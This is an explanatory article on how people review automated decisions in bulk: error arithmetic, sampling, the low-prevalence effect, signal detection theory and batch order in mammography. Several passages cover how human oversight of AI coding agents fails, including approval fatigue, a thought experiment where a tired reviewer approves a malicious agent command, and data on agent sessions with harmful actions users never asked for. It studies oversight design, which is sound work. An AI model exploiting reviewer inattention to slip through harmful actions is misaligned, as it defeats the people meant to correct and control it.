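# Batching, sampling, routing and timeouts in human review of automated decisions

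## How people review decisions that machines make in bulk

In human review of automated decisions, people check what software has decided and overturn it where necessary. This becomes difficult with high-volume automated decisions, which a program makes by the thousands or millions using the same method, each about a particular customer, post, bill or file. Most take effect without anyone looking at them. There are few reviewers by comparison, and the number of mistakes they stop depends on which decisions reach them, what form those decisions arrive in, and what happens to an action while it waits for an answer.

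### Four kinds of decision

Refunds are the simplest case. A customer reports that a parcel never arrived, and a program checks the complaint against the delivery record, then issues or declines the refund. A mistake costs the customer or the retailer a small amount of money, and the retailer can usually correct it later.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a short record of each moderation decision. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion of these records for a period of 180 days, or about 21 million a day, and the platforms labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage is questionable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the platforms' half-yearly reports and found that Facebook and Instagram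 described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

Insurance claims have gone through software for much longer. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays doctors and hospitals through private contractors. These contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023 and paid out about $431.5 billion, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Their software checks that a claim is complete, then looks for duplicates, then applies over 4.5 million coding rules, which block errors such as a bill for trimming 13 toenails. A person may review a suspected duplicate that the rules cannot settle. Private insurers have also automated some of their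 work, using newer tools. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 US states were already using AI for some part of their operations.

The newest kind of decision to review is the command that a coding agent runs. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes software and also operates the computer, for example by listing files, installing packages, deleting directories or uploading results. Until recently, the usual safeguard was a prompt that asked the user to allow or refuse each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions per day and that users approved 97% of the prompts. In August 2026, the company made an automated check the default on most of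 its subscription plans, so software now makes most of these decisions.

### Why nobody checks every one

TikTok's EU figures show how much work it would take to recheck every automated removal. Social Media Today reports that the platform removed around 104 million uploads there in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators for the region. That is about 98 million unreviewed removals, or some 145 per moderator per day with no days off. At two minutes each, rechecking them would take each moderator nearly five hours a day. The staff could barely manage this if they did nothing else, and it would not cover posts that the software had wrongly left up.

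In 2012, all of Medicare's review contractors together carried out only about 1.4 million reviews against more than a billion claims, or roughly one for every 700. The count comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and was relayed by AAPC, a US organisation for medical coders. It is old, but the number of claims has not shrunk since.

An organisation can also review every item by spending very little time on each. A lawsuit reported by CBS News alleges that doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the suit. If the numbers are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on these denials, and it is hard to see what a doctor could have learned about a patient in 1.2 seconds.

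Reviewers are short of attention as much as time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate steps and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and that people who must approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) rightly treats the same worry as a question of how to allocate limited human attention. It describes two automated guards that decide when to stop a coding agent and ask a human. One asks five times, and the reviewer reads each request with care. The other asks hundreds of times, mostly about harmless actions, and gets a worse result despite the extra oversight, because by the three-hundredth request the reviewer is clicking "approve" out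 of habit and lets the malicious command through. This is a thought experiment, and how steeply attention falls in practice would have to be measured.

### Before the action or after it

A person can review an automated decision before or after it takes effect. In approval before action, the action waits until a person approves it. In review after action, the reviewer looks for mistakes to reverse. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build software around language models, describes both as common in agents, along with a mixed arrangement in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then stops to ask. This arrangement requires approval before action in a chosen minority of cases.

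For a few services prone to overuse, including cosmetic procedures and nonemergency ambulance transport, Medicare requires authorisation in advance or reviews the claim before paying. For most other services it pays first, and contractors later audit a selection of claims and try to recover money that should not have been paid. In *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, uses separate methods to estimate the savings from automated checks, reviews before payment and recoveries after payment.

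Approval before action delays every decision, including the correct ones. MedPAC explains that a contractor must by law pay a claim that has no defects within 30 days or owe the provider interest, so contractors cannot hold a billion claims for inspection. Review after action delays nobody, but it helps only as far as the organisation can undo what was done. A retailer can write off a bad refund or pay a wrongly refused one. A platform can restore a removed post, though perhaps after the event it was about. A company cannot take back its source code once an agent has published it.

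### The terms and the arithmetic

An action class is a set of automated decisions of the same kind to which an organisation applies one review rule, for example all refunds below a certain amount. In a low-error class, typically under 1% of the decisions are wrong.

Prevalence is the share of items shown to a reviewer that are wrong. It equals the error rate of the whole class only if the reviewer sees a random selection. If a filter picks out suspicious items, prevalence is higher in the review queue than in the class. The catch rate is the share of wrong items shown to a reviewer that the reviewer marks as wrong. A false alarm is a correct decision that a reviewer marks as wrong. An escaped error is a wrong decision that takes effect uncaught, either because no one reviewed it or because the reviewer missed it.

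For a class of N decisions with error rate p, of which people review a share s with catch rate h, the number of escaped errors is

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − s × h)

A class of N decisions, of which a share p are wrong, contains N × p errors. If reviewers see a random share s of the class and catch a share h of the errors they see, they catch N × p × s × h errors. Doubling the amount of review therefore catches no more errors if reviewers' attention falls enough to halve the catch rate. For example, reviewing 20% of a class with a catch rate of 0.4 catches as many errors as reviewing 10% with a catch rate of 0.8.

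Some of the formula's assumptions don't hold in real review processes. It assumes that items are selected at random; if the selection is targeted, the number of errors caught is the number of items reviewed times the error rate among them times h. It treats h as fixed, but catch rates tend to fall when errors are rare and queues are long, so s and h are not independent. It counts errors rather than money lost, so each class needs its own loss per error. It also leaves out false alarms. When review happens after the decision has been acted on, an error that a reviewer catches doesn't count as escaped, but it may already have done harm.

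Even the error rate, p, can be hard to estimate. Medicare's official rate of improper payments was 6.55% in fiscal year 2025, but that is a share of dollars, not of claims, and most of it reflects insufficient documentation, so an unknown part of those payments may have been proper. Platforms' figures are even harder to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues collected the performance figures that platforms reported for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall (the share of violating items that the software catches) of 0.15%. Both can be true, because when nearly all posts are harmless, a program that flags almost nothing is right almost every time. A designer who took p to be 1.1% from the accuracy figure would learn nothing about the violations that the software missed.

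A small p is also less reassuring than it seems when N is large. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for the same period, meaning that 97.6% of what its software flagged was a real violation. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million uploads in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically. If the precision figure holds for all the automated removals, the software wrongly took down about 2.5 million uploads.

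### Four choices

When the number of reviewers is fixed, a designer has four main choices, and most review processes involve all four, if only by default. Batching groups similar items so that a reviewer either judges them in sequence or settles them all with one decision. Sampling sends reviewers a set share of the actions in a class. This share, the sampling rate (s in the formula), matters most in low-error classes. Routing sends each decision to the accountable person, the named person who must answer for its result and has the authority to change it. A timeout determines what happens when no one responds within a set time. Under a hold-by-default timeout, an action that nobody has approved by then does not proceed.

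### The refund example

This example uses an invented retailer and invented numbers. An AI agent handles the retailer's customer accounts and makes 20,000 decisions a day in three action classes. Class A is small refunds, Class B is larger refunds, and Class C is account closures. Closures are hard to reverse because the customer has often gone elsewhere by the time anyone reviews the decision.

| | Class A: small refunds | Class B: larger refunds | Class C: account closures | All |
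|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 18,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 0.68% |
| Errors a day | 90 | 36 | 10 | 136 |
| Loss per error | $30 | $300 | $2,000 | |
| Loss a day with no review | $2,700 | $10,800 | $20,000 | $33,500 |
| Minutes to review one item | 2 | 2 | 4 | |
| Minutes to review all | 36,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 40,400 |

Two thirds of the errors are in Class A, while Class C, with 1% of the decisions, accounts for about 60% of the loss.

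The retailer's five reviewers each have six hours a day for the work, or 1,800 minutes in total. Checking every decision takes 40,400 minutes, which would require about 112 reviewers, more than twenty times the current team.

The obvious way for the five reviewers to divide their 1,800 minutes, though not the best, is to draw items at random from the whole day's output, in proportion to the size of each class. They get through about 890 decisions, or 4.5% of the output. With a catch rate of 0.7, they stop about 4 errors and miss 132, saving the retailer roughly $1,000 of its $33,500. If they also wrongly mark one correct decision in a hundred, they raise about 9 false alarms, or about two for every error they catch.

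The catch rate of 0.7 is an assumption to use until there is evidence to replace it, and it may be too high. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. A known mistake like this, put in front of reviewers to measure their catch rate, is called a planted error. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic published the result as part of its case for replacing the prompts with its own classifier, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. They were also busy with another task, whereas the retailer's reviewers only review. The 13.6% rate does not carry over to refunds, but it shows that a catch rate can be far below 0.7. If the retailer hired its 112 reviewers and checked everything, 41 errors a day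 would escape at a catch rate of 0.7, and about 118 would escape at 13.6%.

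## Why reviewers miss rare errors

The same reviewers, looking for the same mistakes, miss a larger share of them when mistakes are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it matters most in low-error classes. At two minutes an item and an error rate of 0.5%, someone reviewing the retailer's small refunds will see one wrong decision every 400 minutes on average, which is longer than the six-hour working day.

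The best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that imitated X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe later noted that false alarms fell as misses rose (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 2016, which gives the low prevalence as 2%).

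Older vigilance experiments had already found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals were brief, so a person could miss one through a moment's inattention. Wolfe's volunteers missed rare targets even though each image, like a refund record, stayed on the screen until they moved on.

### How much evidence a reviewer needs

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements, explains much of this. Suppose a reviewer's overall impression of how wrong a decision looks is a single number. Wrong decisions score higher on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because an honest customer can have an odd history and a bad refund can look routine.

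Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It depends on the reviewer's skill and on the information available. The decision threshold is the score above which the reviewer calls an item wrong. Psychologists record it as the criterion, c, which is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A strict reviewer, who demands a lot of evidence before calling anything wrong, has a high c. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

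catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A higher c lowers both rates. A higher d′ raises the catch rate and lowers the false-alarm rate, so better information helps on both counts while a change of threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

The retailer's reviewers, with a catch rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, have a d′ of 2.85 and a c of 0.90. If they wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, they would set

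c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is now the prevalence in their queue. At a prevalence of 50% this gives zero. At 0.68%, the error rate of the retailer's whole output, it gives 1.75. The table applies three thresholds to one day's 20,000 decisions, as though the retailer had enough reviewers with this sensitivity to check them all.

| | Neutral threshold (c = 0) | Assumed so far (c = 0.90) | Fewest mistakes (c = 1.75) |
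|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 92% | 70% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.7% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Errors caught, of 136 | 126 | 95 | 51 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 41 | 85 |
| False alarms | 1,530 | 199 | 15 |
| Misses and false alarms together | 1,540 | 240 | 100 |

When errors are rare, a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible has good reason to flag a decision only on strong evidence, and will let most of the errors through. At a catch rate of 37%, the five reviewers who check 890 randomly drawn decisions a day stop about two errors instead of four.

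A strict threshold for flagging is a mistake only because a miss costs more than a false alarm. The formula accounts for this if (1 − p)/p is multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. An average error costs the retailer $246. If a false alarm costs $5 of somebody's time, the best threshold catches about 85% of errors and produces about 700 false alarms a day. Reviewers are unlikely to choose that threshold on their own, because nearly every decision they flagged would turn out to be correct and they would feel they were doing the job badly.

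### When a reviewer stops looking

The formulas assume that the reviewer has examined the whole item, but reviewers often haven't. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that searchers also have a quitting threshold, the time they will spend before answering that nothing is there. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe this two-threshold model as a leading account of the effect. As targets become rare, the decision threshold rises, so people want more evidence before reporting a target, and the quitting threshold falls, so they spend less time looking.

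Eye-tracking supports the idea that people quit searching early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed lay in areas they had never looked at directly. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. Their average score, the share of targets found minus the share of false alarms, fell from 0.56 when half of the displays held a T to 0.40 when a tenth did. Students who took longer before answering "absent" did much better on the rare targets. The correlation was 0.79, which is very strong for a psychology experiment, though it doesn't prove that making the others slow down would have helped them.

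A refund reviewer with a raised decision threshold notices a conflict in the delivery record but approves the refund because the conflict seems too slight. If the quitting threshold is lowered, the reviewer never opens the record. Asking reviewers to be more suspicious addresses only the raised decision threshold. The retailer can detect a lowered quitting threshold from its logs, which would show less time per item and fewer records opened.

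### Radiologists in their own clinic

Students looking for letters have little at stake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists doing their ordinary work. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with a cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names into a hospital's breast-screening workload. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

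The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False positives were more common in the session, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, but that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the session was a study, and they read the cases away from the clinic. Evans and colleagues answer that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the cases looked like real patients. This is persuasive about motivation but less so about interruptions and time pressure. Using the formulas above, we can calculate from the reported rates that c rises from −0.28 in the session to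 0.16 in the clinic, as the theory predicts, but d′ also falls, from 1.8 to 1.4. A change of decision threshold alone would not change d′. Shorter searches, a busier setting or, with only 50 cancers, chance could account for the fall.

Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners, so expertise clearly doesn't prevent them. He suggests that rarity may explain perhaps half of the cancers that breast screening misses, though this is a guess from one hospital's figures.

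### The meta-analysis

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a target prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. The average difference in the criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative sign means people were stricter when targets were rare. This difference is measured in standard deviations of the criterion in the studies compared, so it can't go straight into the table above, but it is very large by the usual standards of psychology. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), which is consistent with no change. Neither the kind of image nor the searcher's expertise reliably changed the shift in the criterion.

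Smaller studies reported larger shifts, and a statistical test for this pattern (Egger's test) was significant at p = 0.013. The pattern could arise if researchers left small studies with weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, and note that the predicted range for future studies, from −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative. That range is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They included only published, peer-reviewed work and left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because of missing data. The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.80.

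The evidence has a more serious gap for low-error classes. Most of the experiments set low prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly linearly, by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Extending that line downwards predicts almost no change between 1% and 0.1%, since they are less than a point apart. The signal detection formula predicts a substantial change because it depends on the ratio, and errors at 0.1% are ten times rarer than at 1%.

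The little evidence from that range favours the formula. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may reflect how recognisable they were. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer can become good at catching a common mistake, such as a refund paid twice, but miss a kind that turns up once a year. A class-wide error rate hides this difference.

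### When rarity makes people less strict

Some experiments have found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer after the first 200, participants began to count as blue some purplish dots they had earlier rejected. The same shift happened with threatening faces and with written proposals for scientific studies, which are closer to a review queue. As unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. With the dots, neither telling participants that blue would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented the shift.

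Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback determines which of the two effects occurs. They showed each participant 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in each set the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and looser when they didn't, but their sensitivity hardly changed.

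The proposed explanation is that people can track how often they answer "yes" and, if they get feedback, how often they are wrong. Without feedback, they notice that they are answering "yes" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by answering "yes" more readily. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because nearly every item is a non-target, and become more cautious about answering "yes". When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with shapes, people who had done the feedback part first stayed strict after the feedback stopped.

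In image-search tasks, removing feedback usually weakens the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Across the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial increased the shift towards strictness by 0.97, with a wide confidence interval (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which people became stricter with feedback and showed no reliable shift without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* used photographs of skin lesions and found a reversal without feedback that was too weak to be statistically reliable. It also found that people who had completed a low-prevalence block with feedback stayed stricter in the next block. If this holds for refunds, a reviewer who spends the morning on the retailer's small refunds may keep using the same threshold for account closures in the afternoon.

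The mammography result seems to contradict this, since radiologists in a clinic get only partial feedback and still missed more cancers when cancers were rare. The most likely explanation is that feedback has its effect by teaching people how rare the targets are. Radiologists already know this from their training, and a reviewer knows it too if a manager has announced that the agent is right 99.3% of the time.

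Reviewers of automated decisions rarely learn the right answer for each item. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that security staff would not be needed to check identity documents if anyone already knew the right answer. The feedback a reviewer does get is mainly about false alarms. For example, customers complain when a reviewer blocks a valid refund but keep quiet when they receive an undeserved one. The reviewer therefore has reason to become more lenient.

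Concept change is the greater risk when the judgement is a matter of degree, reviewers get no feedback, and errors have recently become less common. Suppose the retailer improves its agent and the error rate for larger refunds falls from 2% to 0.5%. Reviewers who are used to finding two problems in a hundred may start to flag refunds for untidy paperwork. The share of flagged items would then stay much the same, and a manager watching that share would conclude that the new agent was no better than the old one. If reviewers had instead become more reluctant to flag refunds, the flagged share would fall faster than the error rate and make the agent look better than it was. The manager can't tell these cases apart from the flagged share alone, but can by checking how reviewers handle items with a known answer, including planted errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines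 planted errors as a remedy.

There is some dispute about how general concept change is. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments in which it affected judgements of women's body size but not of men's. They also trained a small neural network on a similar sequence and found the reverse effect, with the network identifying only 61% of the items in the category that had become rare. Like the refund reviewer in the right-hand column of the table, the network had learned to minimise mistakes, which is evidently not what people do without feedback.

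### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

In all of these experiments, the participants' only task was to look and judge. Someone supervising a coding agent has other work to do. The most direct test of this is Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which 1,053 testers each received one dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Approving the command had no effect, because the research vendor running the study had changed only the text of the prompt.

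The testers refused 13.6% of these 1,053 dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the check let through, or 5%. That leaves 137 that both stopped and 110 that neither did. Adding a human reviewer like these testers behind the check would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

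Catch rates also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed the same throughout.

The sample is large enough that the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so chance matters less than the study's other limits. Anthropic had an interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably lowered their catch rate, though nobody has measured by how much. Each tester was also shown only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the data whether a seventh of the testers read every prompt and the rest read none, or everyone read about one prompt in seven. The first would be a reason to choose reviewers carefully, and the second would be a reason to show them fewer prompts.

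Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in the experiment. Without one, readers can't calculate d′ or c, and a check that blocked nearly everything would also have scored well. Anthropic's figures from ordinary use suggest that the check didn't do this, since one customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that the check blocks something in only about 10% of sessions. However, those sessions involved different people and commands from the experiment.

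Some evidence comes from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to either mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Commenting on the results in August 2026, software developer Simon Willison accepted that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

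Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these objections to close.

### Rarity, habit, fatigue and deference

Reviewers may approve a bad action because bad actions are rare, because approving has become a habit, because they are tired after a long day, or because a machine proposed the action and machines are usually right. These causes have different remedies, although managers tend to call them all inattention. The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

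Rarity is by far the best-supported explanation for why reviewers miss rare errors. In laboratory experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when the targets were made rarer and the task stayed the same. The mammography study was less tightly controlled, but it tested professionals on the same cancers at different prevalences. No comparable experiment has used refunds, insurance claims or commands. The closest task to office work is the review of research proposals in Levari and colleagues' study, where people became more willing to reject proposals as unethical ones became rarer, the opposite of the shift that would explain misses.

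Habituation means that a response becomes automatic through repetition. It could explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, but so could at least three other things. Testers may have grown tired. Each harmless prompt may also have taught them that dangerous ones were rare, which would be the low-prevalence effect again. Or the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, since Anthropic doesn't say that the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. To isolate habituation, an experimenter would have to change only the look of the prompt partway through. The closest evidence is that users who reject only 3% of permission prompts reject far more of the agent's plans, so they can still say no, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

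A stricter decision threshold can't explain much of Anthropic's result. The planted commands were so plainly dangerous that anyone who read and understood one would have had enough evidence to meet even a strict threshold. Most of the testers probably didn't read them, as we would expect if their quitting threshold was very low. Lyu and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. After targets became rare, people who had received feedback failed to report even some of the most obvious ones.

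Fleck and Mitroff proposed in 2007 that people often see a rare target but press "absent" out of habit before they have fully processed it. In their laboratory experiment, the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that later experiments, including one of their own, failed to reproduce this result, so habitual keypresses seem to explain little of the effect in visual search. Nobody has run the same test on permission prompts. An undo button might help more there, because people have had far more practice answering those prompts than participants have had with the search task.

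Fatigue is a loss of attention over time that rest can restore. Peltier and Becker measured it separately, with a 15-minute task in which students watched a stream of letters for an X that followed an A. Students whose performance declined less during this task also found more of the rare targets, but the correlation was only 0.29, so fatigue accounted for about 8% of the variation in how many they found. A reviewer's shift is much longer than 15 minutes, so radiologists' results over long runs of mammograms are a better guide to what happens later in the day.

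Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain alert to it. Mitchell and colleagues list it among several biases that weaken oversight of AI agents, along with anchoring, in which people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. They don't measure how much automation bias contributes to low catch rates.

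The experiments described here don't measure deference to the machine either. In the laboratory searches for tools and letters, no machine proposed an answer, so the low-prevalence effect can arise without deference. The mammograms carried marks from detection software, but the radiologists had these marks in both the clinic and the later session, so they alone can't explain the difference. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent wrote all the commands, and there was no comparison group that believed a colleague had written them.

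In daily work, it is hard to tell whether reviewers miss errors because they defer to the agent or because errors are rare. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time gives reviewers both a reason to trust it and very few errors to find. The retailer could separate the two causes by giving two groups of reviewers the same refunds and showing the agent's decisions to only one group. If the group that can't see the decisions catches more errors, the difference is due to deference, and the retailer could reduce it by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. If both groups miss the same share of errors, hiding the agent's decisions won't help, and the retailer has to change how often reviewers encounter an error.

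## Reviewing similar decisions one after another

A reviewer's catch rate may also depend on the order of the queue. The retailer's agent refunds customers for lost parcels, damaged goods and duplicate charges, and reviewers who take these refunds as they arrive switch between kinds every few minutes. The retailer could instead show a reviewer thirty lost-parcel refunds in a row and then thirty for damage. This is the mildest form of batching because the reviewer still decides on each refund separately, whereas in bulk approval a reviewer approves or rejects the whole group at once.

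Sorting a queue takes almost no effort. It doesn't change the sampling rate or the error rate, so any benefit has to come from reviewers catching more errors, raising fewer false alarms or finishing sooner.

### Reasons for and against grouping

The best-studied argument for grouping similar decisions is perceptual adaptation. The visual system adjusts to whatever it has been looking at, so common features fade and unusual ones become easier to see. Something similar may happen with records. After 29 lost-parcel refunds in which the courier's last scan was at a depot, a thirtieth with a scan at the customer's door stands out. In a mixed queue, the reviewer might miss it because they have nothing recent to compare it with. Grouping also lets the reviewer keep one policy in mind and open the same kinds of records each time, and it makes two customers with the same complaint more likely to get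 the same answer.

On the other hand, reviewing similar items in a row can lead people to speed up. They may also start to judge each item against the last one instead of against the policy. And if the first 29 refunds were correct, the reviewer will expect the thirtieth to be correct too, which is how the low-prevalence effect begins.

Most of these arguments on both sides imply that reviewers will work faster and flag fewer items as a batch goes on. A manager who sees this in the logs needs to know how the catch rate changed to tell whether the reviewers have become more skilled or more careless.

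### Mammograms in order of density

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists already read mammograms in batches and follow-up later shows which women had cancer. Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so cancers are harder to see in dense breasts.

In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) had 13 radiologists read the same 150 examinations in three orders. Half of the women had cancer. One order was random, and another ran from the least dense breasts to the densest. For the third, a neural network trained without human labels placed mammograms next to the ones they most resembled.

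The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the decision threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it equals the chance that a reader will find a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A reader who merely becomes stricter moves along the curve without changing the area. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory,

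AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

In a conference poster on the experiment, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) report an AUC of 0.921 for the random order and 0.934 for the density order. In a thousand pairs of one cancer and one healthy case, the radiologists would rank 13 more pairs correctly with the density order. By the formula, d′ rises from 2.0 to 2.1. Reading time fell from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds per examination, which saves roughly an hour per thousand.

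The catch rate was 81% in both orders, so the improvement seems to come from fewer false alarms, which fell from 14% to 11%. In the journal article, Gommers and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.04 for that difference but did not count it as evidence of a change. The machine-learned order didn't help. Its AUC was 0.92, and the radiologists took 28.4 seconds, slightly longer than with the random order.

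It isn't clear why one kind of similarity helped and the other did not. Radboudumc, the hospital that ran the experiment, reports in a news item, *Study suggests reordering mammograms may improve breast cancer detection* (2024), that radiologists perceived images as denser after seeing less dense ones, which fits the adaptation theory. The network may have matched images on features unrelated to how a cancer looks. Or the gain may have come mostly from the steady progression from easy to hard cases rather than from similarity. Nobody has tested the reverse order, from dense to less dense, which would help to separate these explanations. The gain was small and came from a single experiment with an unrealistically high prevalence of 50%, so a designer shouldn't assume that a general-purpose similarity score will produce the same gain.

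### The first few cases

The other radiology studies looked at how performance changes with position in a batch of items of the same general kind, and did not sort cases by similarity. Sensitivity is the medical term for the catch rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed 121,652 three-dimensional mammography examinations that 15 US radiologists had read in ordinary practice. The false-alarm rate fell from 15.5% at the first examination in a batch to 10.5% after three, while the change in the catch rate, from 82.6% to 84.2%, was not significant. When they adjusted for differences between patients, readers and times of day, the fall in false alarms was much smaller, from 11.5% to 9.4%. Reading time for healthy cases fell from 3.2 to 2.7 minutes.

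AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* reports that Abbey's team considers this consistent with perceptual adaptation. It would also be consistent with radiologists settling into the task. Either way, restarting after an interruption brings back the slower readings and extra false alarms.

More than half of the raw drop in false alarms disappeared with the adjustment, because the first cases in a batch are often unusual. The problem is worse in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study of 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. The radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per thousand readings in the first three positions and 3.8 beyond position 66. Their catch rate appeared to fall from 93.2% to 83.7%.

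Much of this is an artefact. Backmann and colleagues believe that when waiting times were long, radiographers or the first reader told the next radiologist which cases looked suspicious, and the radiologist read those first. The warning made these cancers easy to catch, and taking them out of the normal order left fewer cancers in the rest of the batch. Among readings done singly, with no others within 15 minutes, the rate was 47.7 cancers per thousand. A refund team's data would show the same artefact if colleagues passed each other suspicious refunds to check first thing in the morning.

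### The hundredth case

Backmann and colleagues therefore left out the first three positions when estimating the trend over a batch, and adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their rates using the signal detection formulas.

| Position in batch | 10 | 60 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 88.6% | 87.7% | 85.9% |
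| False-alarm rate | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Median reading time | 35 seconds | 27 seconds | 23 seconds |
| d′ | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Decision threshold, c | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

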